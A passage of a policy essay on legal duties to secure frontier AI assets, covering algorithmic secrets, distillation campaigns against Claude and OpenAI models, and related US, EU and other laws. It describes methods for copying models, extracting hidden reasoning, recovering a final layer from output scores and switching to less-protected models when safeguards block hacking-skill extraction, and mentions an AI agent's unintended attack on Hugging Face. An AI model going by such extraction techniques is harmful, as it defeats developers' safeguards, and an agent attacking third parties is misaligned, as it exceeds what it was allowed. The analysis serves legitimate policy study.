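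A legal duty to protect methods can be useful even though companies already want to keep them from competitors. Companies want to keep their weights secret too, and legislators still thought those needed a law. When a developer decides how much to spend on security, it weighs the cost against the loss to its own business, not the harm to everyone else. The gap between private and public interest is widest after a theft, when the company may prefer not to disclose it. OpenAI's decision in 2023 not to call the FBI may have been sensible for OpenAI, but it left the government unaware that somebody had stolen information about a leading AI system.

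Opponents can point out that AI research has depended on publication. The transformer (the network design behind almost all language models) and the Chinchilla rule were both published by companies that could have kept them secret. A duty to secure unpublished methods would not forbid publication, just as the duty to secure unreleased weights does not stop a company from releasing them. But a statute that treats methods as dangerous would give a company's lawyers a new reason to object to publishing a paper.

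Secrecy also slows defensive work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure of new weaknesses but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Hiding a weakness until engineers have replaced the weak system is clearly better if others won't find it soon. But no one knows whether they will, and if they do, hiding it mainly delays the repair.

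Staff mobility is a more serious problem for a broad duty. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many people credit that rule with helping its technology industry grow. A developer legally required to keep its methods from leaving could hardly comply without watching its researchers closely and discouraging them from changing jobs. A duty limited to documents, code and experiment records would avoid most of this problem. It would have covered what Ding did, but not a researcher who remembers how a model works.

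The duty would also need an exception for whistleblowers. Illinois already forbids contracts that prevent certain employees from telling officials about catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, and federal trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report suspected crimes to the government. But the Illinois rule mainly protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher without that responsibility who noticed something dangerous in a training method might be less sure that they were allowed to show it to anyone.

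Protecting algorithmic secrets is hardest to reconcile with outside scrutiny. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report on Anthropic, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI automation caused most of the continuing acceleration. This was one of the report's most important findings, and outside researchers have to take it largely on trust. If the law required Anthropic to protect its methods, the company could defend even wider redactions as compliance.

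Secrecy does not always conflict this much with public reporting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The severity of the conflict seems to depend on the subject. An evaluator can describe many risks from AI agents without explaining how a company trains the agents, but can hardly explain why research is speeding up without discussing the research.

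A narrow duty seems easier to justify than a broad one. It could require developers to describe how they secure training code and research records, and to report serious thefts confidentially to the government. It would have to exempt voluntary publication, what employees remember, and disclosures to officials and approved evaluators. The standard could be lower than for weights, since RAND has separate security levels for methods. Findings that would directly help an attacker, such as a way to break common encryption, deserve protection closer to that given to weights, because the developer would bear so little of the harm if they were stolen.

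Legislators would still need to define what the duty covers so that developers know what they must protect. Training code is fairly easy to identify, but "algorithmic insights", the term in the EU Code's drafts, could mean anything from a complete recipe to a remark in a meeting.

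## Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor that can't steal a developer's weights or research notes can still buy answers from the developer's model and train another model on them. The developer loses no files, and anyone with an account can collect at least some of these answers.

### Imitating a model and recovering its weights

An outsider who wants to distil a model usually starts with their own base model. They write many prompts for the skills they want, such as fixing software bugs, and send them to the stronger model. They then discard the poor answers and fine-tune their base model on the rest. The stronger model can also grade the attempts of the outsider's model during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude this way.

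The most useful material for copying a model is often the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. Developers usually hide this text and show customers a summary. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), student models that OpenAI trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better when they learned from the exact reasoning than when they learned from summaries.

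Recovering a model's weights through its interface is much harder. In 2024, a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all depend on the same h numbers. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can therefore work out h and then the layer's weights, up to an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google restricted access to the scores after the team warned them.

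The last layer is a small part of a large model. In a model with a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 16,000, it contains 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 percent of the total. Researchers have recovered only tiny networks in full. Distillation already works on leading models, but it produces a different model with some of the same abilities.

### The reported campaigns

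OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences. Lawfare reports that Google and Anthropic made similar accusations against Chinese companies that month.

Anthropic published the first detailed counts. It said three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax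 redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, and the company accused seven Chinese developers in all.

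| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | What Anthropic says the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on some customers' requests and extracted hidden reasoning |
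| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

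The periods differ, so the totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. The totals also count exchanges that weren't training examples. Alibaba, for instance, used Claude to help build its research infrastructure, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it already had.

OpenAI reported another campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Since early July, the operators had been extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models by manipulating the models into reproducing it. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

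### Replies and independent evidence

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered Anthropic's June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared. The article quotes Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American allegations in September, according to eSecurity Planet.

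Distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. The accusations against the Chinese companies concern fake accounts, stolen payment details and the scale of the copying.

Most of the evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic matched internet addresses and data attached to the requests with each company's infrastructure, and in Moonshot's case with the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check those matches. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the attack to Moonshot. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way, researchers objected that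 evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the US companies in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list. The agencies believe the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

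Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. They also state that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the only distillation case involving Fable in Anthropic's September report seems to be Zhipu's.

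Large campaigns still very likely took place. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, and they describe similar methods and name some of the same companies. But both would benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals, so their agreement is better evidence that the copying happened than of its exact scale.

### How much ability the copies gain

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim in February, that Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

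Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to a model's capabilities. DeepSeek's models were among the strongest in China, yet in February Anthropic had attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax. The September figures weaken this argument, but they count exchanges from July 2026, which can't explain how good DeepSeek's earlier models were. DeepSeek may also have collected data from other developers, or in ways Anthropic missed.

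The agencies' figures of billions of tokens and millions of exchanges imply roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many, so the copied answers could hardly replace pre-training. But they would be a very large dataset for fine-tuning, which can work with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation probably saves much of the work of post-training for a rival that can already build a strong base model.

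The main safety question is whether copying a model transfers its dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help create biological or cyber threats even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If other researchers confirm this, developers can't prevent the transfer by having their models refuse dangerous questions. Sokhansanj proposes that a US government testing centre study this risk, including whether people could get the same help from existing open-weight models.

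### Testing the laws on the Alibaba campaign

Suppose that Anthropic's account of the Alibaba campaign is right and that the Claude models involved took 2×10^26 operations to train. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the actual figures. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the state laws might not cover the weights of the models in the campaign.

The state clause on weights covers "unauthorized modification or transfer", and here nobody modified or moved any weights. The clause covers only numerical parameters, and none of Claude's ended up in Alibaba's model, though Anthropic could argue that the model contains some of what Claude's weights had learned. The result is the same in California, New York and Illinois, whatever "unreleased" means. Parameter extraction would fit the clause better, since someone who recovers a layer's weights has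 arguably transferred them.

Anthropic would not have to report the campaign as weight theft either, even if the new model later contributed to someone's death, because the fake accounts had access to Claude's answers but not its weights.

The states have a slightly better argument under the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a developer's deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to mass harm. Selling a model that rivals are known to be distilling might do so. However, the incident that causes the harm must also involve a frontier model. If Alibaba's model did the damage, it would have to exceed the computing threshold itself, and the computing used to train the model it was distilled from probably doesn't count toward its total. A state would have a much easier case if the developer had promised in its framework to detect distillation and then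 hadn't tried.

The EU Code's rules on interfaces and outgoing data are meant to protect parameters. They would help against someone trying to recover a layer or steal a weight file, but someone distilling the model needs only the ordinary answers that the service provides to its users. Even at 4,000 bytes each, 151 million answers total about 600 gigabytes, spread over three months and thousands of accounts.

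Commitment 6 of the Code also covers "unauthorised access", which describes some of the campaign. Access with a stolen key is clearly unauthorised, but access through a paid account held under a false name is harder to classify because the developer gave permission after being deceived.

Article 55 requires adequate "cybersecurity protection" for the model, and the Commission could argue that this includes protection against large-scale copying. Recital 115 supports the argument by listing unauthorised access, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures among the threats. The argument is strongest for hidden reasoning, which the provider has tried to keep secret, and weak for ordinary answers. After the campaign, Claude's weights are still secret and unaltered and the service still runs, so it is hard to say what part of the model the provider failed to protect.

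The Act's wording elsewhere also counts against a broad reading. Article 55 doesn't list specific attacks, but Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems, does. Its list includes "confidentiality attacks", a term security specialists often use for attempts to extract a model or its training data by querying it.

A provider's separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks may fit distillation better. That duty covers risks from the use of a model, including its use to build a dangerous copy. The Commission could therefore ask what a provider does about distillation without having to call the copying a cybersecurity failure. It would still have to show a systemic risk, so a campaign that only produced a cheaper customer-service model wouldn't qualify.

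### Whether developers should have to prevent it

Anthropic's main argument for treating distillation as a safety problem is that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. This is true of safeguards outside the model, such as the separate programs that scan requests for signs of weapons work. The copy could learn some refusals from the original model, but the copier can delete refusals from the training data. A distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe, because the copier can add its own safeguards, but the original developer can't control whether that happens.

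Zhipu's reported behaviour is another argument for a common rule, because one developer's care achieves little if copiers go wherever the defences are weakest. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which Zhipu considered less well protected.

However, developers already have strong commercial reasons to prevent copying, and they seem to be making progress without a legal duty. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. In an OpenAI test described by O’Shei, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both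 companies were measuring their own defences, and copiers have adapted before. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identifies bought transcripts as especially hard to stop, because the developer may see a legitimate app using the model but not see the app's owner selling the conversations afterwards.

A legal duty to prevent copying could also protect developers from competition. Sokhansanj argues that developers trained their models on other people's writing and published research, and shouldn't gain broad new rights to stop others from learning from the results. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point by setting Anthropic's accusations beside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Small companies and academic researchers use distillation too, and the duty would give developers a good excuse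 to refuse them access.

Hiding a model's reasoning also disadvantages ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, sometimes before it does something destructive. A summary helps, but it may leave out signs of trouble.

To detect copying, developers must also watch their customers more closely. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which is normal for business software. Developers can't identify a copier by volume alone, so they also look at payment details, network data and the content of requests. Anthropic can now require suspicious users to prove their identity.

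Even a good detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 99 percent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. A developer could reduce the number of wrongful flags by combining several signals, but a company facing fines for missed campaigns would have a reason to accept more wrongful flags.

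Distillation can also violate privacy. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, company data and working passwords. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. A developer that investigates suspicious traffic, as Anthropic did, can therefore learn a lot about strangers.

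A modest duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. The law could require developers to describe their defences against large-scale copying and report major campaigns confidentially to the government, without requiring them to prevent every case. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish what they found in 2026, but another developer could legally have kept a similar campaign secret.

### Measures against the copier

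The US government has mostly aimed its response at the companies doing the copying. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese companies of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract American models' abilities, according to ASIS International. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that Sokhansanj calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment than as prevention.

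The September advisory recommends, but does not require, that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the collected data is less useful. Altering answers would be unfair to a customer flagged by mistake, who would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

Existing law covers some of the methods copiers use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, doesn't generally apply to someone who merely breaks a website's terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on whether a person was allowed into the part of the system they used, not on why they used it. Sokhansanj thinks the law could still apply to a company that returns through false accounts after the developer has cut it off. The case should be even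 clearer against a company that uses stolen keys.

Trade-secret law doesn't protect answers that any customer can buy. In July, Sokhansanj thought that full hidden reasoning would be different, but saw no evidence that distillers were getting it. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported such extraction in September, so a claim over hidden reasoning now looks considerably stronger. The owner of a trade secret must make reasonable efforts to protect it, which gives developers a legal reason to keep hiding their models' reasoning even where customers would benefit from seeing it.

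These measures would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the United States. Sanctions could still cut such a company off from American customers and suppliers, but China has warned that it will take countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

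## Other laws and pending bills that reach the assets left out

For the assets that the frontier AI laws leave out, American law mostly punishes thieves and gives legal rights to owners who took care to protect their assets. It usually does not require that care, so a developer that guards its training methods badly may lose money and fail in court without breaking any law.

### Trade-secret and computer-crime law

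The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over stolen technical, scientific or business information. The information must have economic value because competitors don't know it, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Weights, training recipes, source code and unpublished test questions can all qualify, so the act covers far more assets than the state clause on weights.

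However, the act requires reasonable measures only from companies that want to sue. If a developer left a training recipe on an internal page that every contractor could open, and a contractor sold it to a foreign military laboratory, a court might decide that the recipe was never a trade secret. The developer would lose its lawsuit, but no regulator could penalise it under the act for what the laboratory did with the recipe. The only sanction for carelessness would be the company's own loss, which it already had a reason to avoid.

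The act is also poorly suited to protecting dangerous findings. A weakness in widely used encryption could be worth a great deal to a criminal, but an honest company can hardly sell it, so a court might doubt that the finding has the kind of economic value the act requires.

Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, and prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with it. The crime includes copying, altering or destroying a secret without permission, but prosecutors must show that the accused intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, so it doesn't cover an employee who ruins a training run out of spite.

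The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the spiteful employee better, because it forbids damaging data or systems without authorisation. It also forbids trafficking in stolen passwords and breaking into computers to obtain any information. Its main gap concerns insiders. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren*, an engineer whose job includes opening a weight file probably doesn't break the act by copying the file for a competitor, although trade-secret law covers that case.

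Neither law can punish an AI agent. To convict anyone at OpenAI of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the break-in. The two laws also do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer who will never face trial in the United States. A duty on the developer is more useful in both situations, because the developer is the one party the authorities can easily reach.

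### What listed companies must disclose

A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule covers any information in the systems a company owns or uses, including rented ones. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have long been listed companies, and Anthropic became one in November 2026.

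In the earlier example of the month-long theft of weights, the state AI laws require no report until someone is hurt. But if the weights came from Anthropic's best model, investors would almost certainly care, and the company would have to announce the theft. It would also have to announce that someone had stolen a training method or copied a code repository, if that mattered enough to the business. The rule written for investors therefore covers the theft of more assets than the reporting duties in the state AI laws do.

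The SEC's disclosure rule is a poor substitute for a safety rule because it covers only incidents that are material to investors. The theft of the same method could be material to a company that sells only AI and immaterial to one the size of Alphabet, even though the danger to the public would be identical. The company first judges whether an incident is material. It may omit technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can delay the disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety. Privately held developers have no such duty.

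Listed companies must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks. As with the state frameworks, companies must describe their practices, but the rule sets no minimum level of security.

### Personal data

Outside the frontier AI laws, user data has the strongest protection of any asset. California, New York and Illinois all have older statutes that require businesses to use reasonable security for certain personal information and to notify residents after a breach. The statutes list the types of information they cover, such as a name together with a social security number or medical details, or an account name together with its password. The lists don't include other valuable user data, such as unreleased software that an engineer pastes into a chatbot.

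The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and requires security appropriate to the risk. Training data often includes personal information, so the GDPR protects part of it. A company must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may protect some model weights. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could realistically extract personal data from the model, the GDPR applies to the model itself. That would include a small distilled model that falls below every threshold in the frontier AI laws.

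The GDPR is an odd way to protect a model, because the security it requires depends on the risk to the people whose data the model has memorised. It would not protect a model that could help make a pathogen but had memorised no personal data.

### European network security

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states write into their own law, requires companies in listed sectors to secure the networks and computers they use in their operations. It doesn't list the assets to protect, but it defines an incident as anything that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The duty therefore covers source code, research notes, credentials and evaluation material as well as weights. It is probably the widest protective duty now in force.

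It is unclear whether the directive applies to AI developers. Its sectors include cloud computing and data centres, so it covers many of the companies that host models. Those companies have no duty of their own under the four frontier AI laws. A developer that sells online access to its model might also count as a cloud provider, because the directive's recitals mention software offered as a service. But the directive's definition of cloud computing describes customers drawing on a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources, which fits a rented server much better than a chatbot.

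For cloud and data-centre companies, a 2024 Commission regulation treats an incident as significant if it has led, or could lead, to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. The company must then send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident. This duty applies even if nobody is hurt and the trade secrets don't include model weights.

Google sells cloud services in Europe, so it might now have to report a theft like Ding's, but only if the European rules apply to the part of the group that held the documents. A subsidiary in Ireland may run the European cloud business while a parent company in California holds the research. The regulation refers to the company's own trade secrets, so the theft of a customer's model from a rented server would have to qualify as significant on some other ground, such as the damage it caused.

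### Defence contracts

The US Department of Defense can set security requirements for its suppliers. Its existing rules require contractors to protect certain sensitive information connected with their contracts and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. These rules were not written for a developer's general research, and most of a frontier developer's assets have no connection with a defence contract.

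Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the defence department to write a framework of physical and digital security standards for the AI it acquires, and to use procurement rules to make contractors follow it. The section defines AI to include source code, weights, and the methods and data used to develop the model. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, poisoned data and theft. It applies to companies that store or host the AI as well as those that develop it.

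That list matches what attackers have taken much more closely than the state clause does. But a company can avoid the requirements by not selling to the department, and they don't cover models the department never buys. The section also instructs the department, so contractors have no new duty until the procurement rules change.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls regulate who an owner may send something to. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, and did not restrict weights that anyone could download. The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

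The rule applied to transfers abroad, so it would not have directly required a developer to secure weights stored in Texas. But overseas data centres had to meet security standards to get standing approval. Ordinary export rules also encourage security, because sending a controlled technical file abroad generally doesn't count as an export, and so doesn't need a licence, if the sender encrypts it from end to end and meets certain other conditions.

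The department later used a narrower method, the "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for particular items. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026 covering the Mythos and Fable models. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The reported reason was that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, not that Anthropic had stored the weights badly. A letter of this kind can respond quickly to one model, but it creates no general rule that other developers can look up to see what they have to protect.

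### AI laws in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and uses 10^26 operations as one of its tests for the most advanced systems. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The act has no separate duty to secure weights, code or infrastructure. A regulator could argue that theft is one of the risks a developer must reduce, but that argument would have the same weakness as the indirect arguments about the American framework items. Japan's 2025 AI law mostly covers how the government should promote and coordinate AI, and it also has no duty to secure these assets.

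China's broadest duty is in its Cybersecurity Law, which is older than its rules on generative AI. The law requires network operators to guard their networks against intrusion and prevent the theft or falsification of data. It does not name model weights, but a weight file on a company's network is also data.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on having developers write and publish safety frameworks. This helps explain why a specific duty to secure a model is rare, since countries can agree that a company should explain how it manages risk without agreeing on which assets it must secure.

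### Federal bills in the United States

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to compare with the state laws because of its published details. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its first version on 23 July 2026.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires a framework to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The wording is almost the same as the state clause, but "nonpublic" is better than "unreleased" because it plainly covers private weights behind a product already on sale. The text doesn't add any other assets, such as infrastructure or training methods.

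The bill's definition of a critical safety incident would make a bigger difference. Any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights would count, even if nobody was injured. The developer in the example of the month-long theft would have a reportable incident as soon as its security team found the copying. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had also left out the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

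The July text differs from the state laws in three other ways that affect which assets it protects:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for each framework item, including the one on weights. The state laws set no minimum.
- A company would count as a large developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A research company with revenue of $30 million a year could qualify, while under the state laws it would be far too small.
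- The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it.

The last provision looks like a mistake. As algorithms improve, a regulator would need to lower the threshold to keep equally capable models covered.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the bill would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If so, a state might still be able to require developers to secure their source code, but not to report its theft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, defended uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different sets of state rules.

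Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could refuse approval to a company that guards its systems badly, making protection a condition of the right to release. Whether this would protect anything besides weights depends on what the regulator asks about. Approval at release also comes late, since a thief can take a model while the developer is still testing it. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use would never have to apply.

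The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but names no assets that developers must protect. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external use, and would require models to meet government standards. Officials could use those standards to require security for training clusters or research code, or they could leave these assets out, as the EU Code does with algorithmic insights.

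The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule might do more to protect infrastructure than any list of assets. If it had been law in July 2026, Hugging Face could probably have used it against OpenAI. A developer facing such claims would have a strong financial reason to secure the environments where it tests its agents. The rule would do less to prevent theft, because when a criminal uses a stolen model in an attack, the model's action is intended.

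Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their laws and add to them. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. All three proposals also need to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

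Some narrower federal proposals concern information about security. A bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July would let AI companies share information about distillation and other threats. Schiff and Senator Jim Banks also offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine the measures protecting model weights. The audit wouldn't require developers to improve their security, but it could give legislators better evidence than the public has about how well developers protect their weights.

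### Illinois's other bill

Illinois legislators also considered SB 3444, which is separate from SB 315, the bill they enacted. SB 3444, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would require developers to summarise in their safety protocols their "cybersecurity practices relating to frontier models" and how they secure unreleased weights. Like California's draft of July 2025, it covers cybersecurity in general as well as the weights. Training clusters, employee accounts and monitoring software all relate to frontier models, and training code probably does too.

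But writing a protocol would be voluntary under SB 3444. A developer that published a protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model, would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct.

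The bill has several weaknesses as a way of protecting assets. The protocol needs to contain only a "high-level summary". The developer must have followed it "prior to the release", so a company could arguably neglect security after launch and remain protected from lawsuits. A developer could also satisfy the bill by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. If California's act counted as similar, a company that described only how it secures its weights would qualify, and the bill's wider wording would have no effect.

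A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by a more demanding route, agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements, which include detailed measures for infrastructure and accounts. A company free to choose would probably prefer the easier route.

SB 3444 seems a poor trade for the public. A developer would gain protection against claims over a disaster in exchange for a summary of its security, even though the risk of being sued is a reason to take security seriously. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current General Assembly does not pass it. Once enacted, it would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules for frontier developers.

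### Assets that no protective duty covers

The table below compares duties in force or enacted as of December 2026. It leaves out pending bills, future defence procurement rules and companies' voluntary promises. NIS2 covers an asset only if the company holding it falls under the directive.

Ordinary answers to customers are the only asset that no protective duty clearly covers. A developer whose business falls outside the European rules also has no general American duty to protect its training methods, source code, test material or most dangerous research findings, unless it has promised to do so in its own framework.

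| Asset | State frontier AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | Other duties to protect | Laws against the thief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased weights of a frontier model | Yes, by describing protections and keeping to them | Yes | NIS2; GDPR if personal data is extractable | Trade-secret and computer-crime law |
| Small distilled model | Probably not | Only above 10^25 operations or if designated | NIS2; GDPR if personal data is extractable | Trade-secret and computer-crime law |
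| Training and serving infrastructure | Only indirectly | Yes | NIS2 | Computer-crime law |
| Employee credentials | Only indirectly | Yes, through account controls | NIS2 | Computer-crime law |
| Training methods and source code | No | Only general network protections | NIS2 | Trade-secret and computer-crime law |
| Training data | No | Checks for tampering | NIS2; privacy law for personal data | Trade-secret and computer-crime law |
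| Evaluation material | No | Only general network protections | NIS2 | Trade-secret and computer-crime law |
| Dangerous research findings | No | Only general network protections | NIS2 | Computer-crime law, and perhaps trade-secret law |
| User data | No | Only general network protections | GDPR and state privacy laws for personal data; NIS2 | Computer-crime law |
| Ordinary answers to customers | No | Weak argument under Article 55 | None | Computer-crime law in some cases, such as stolen keys |
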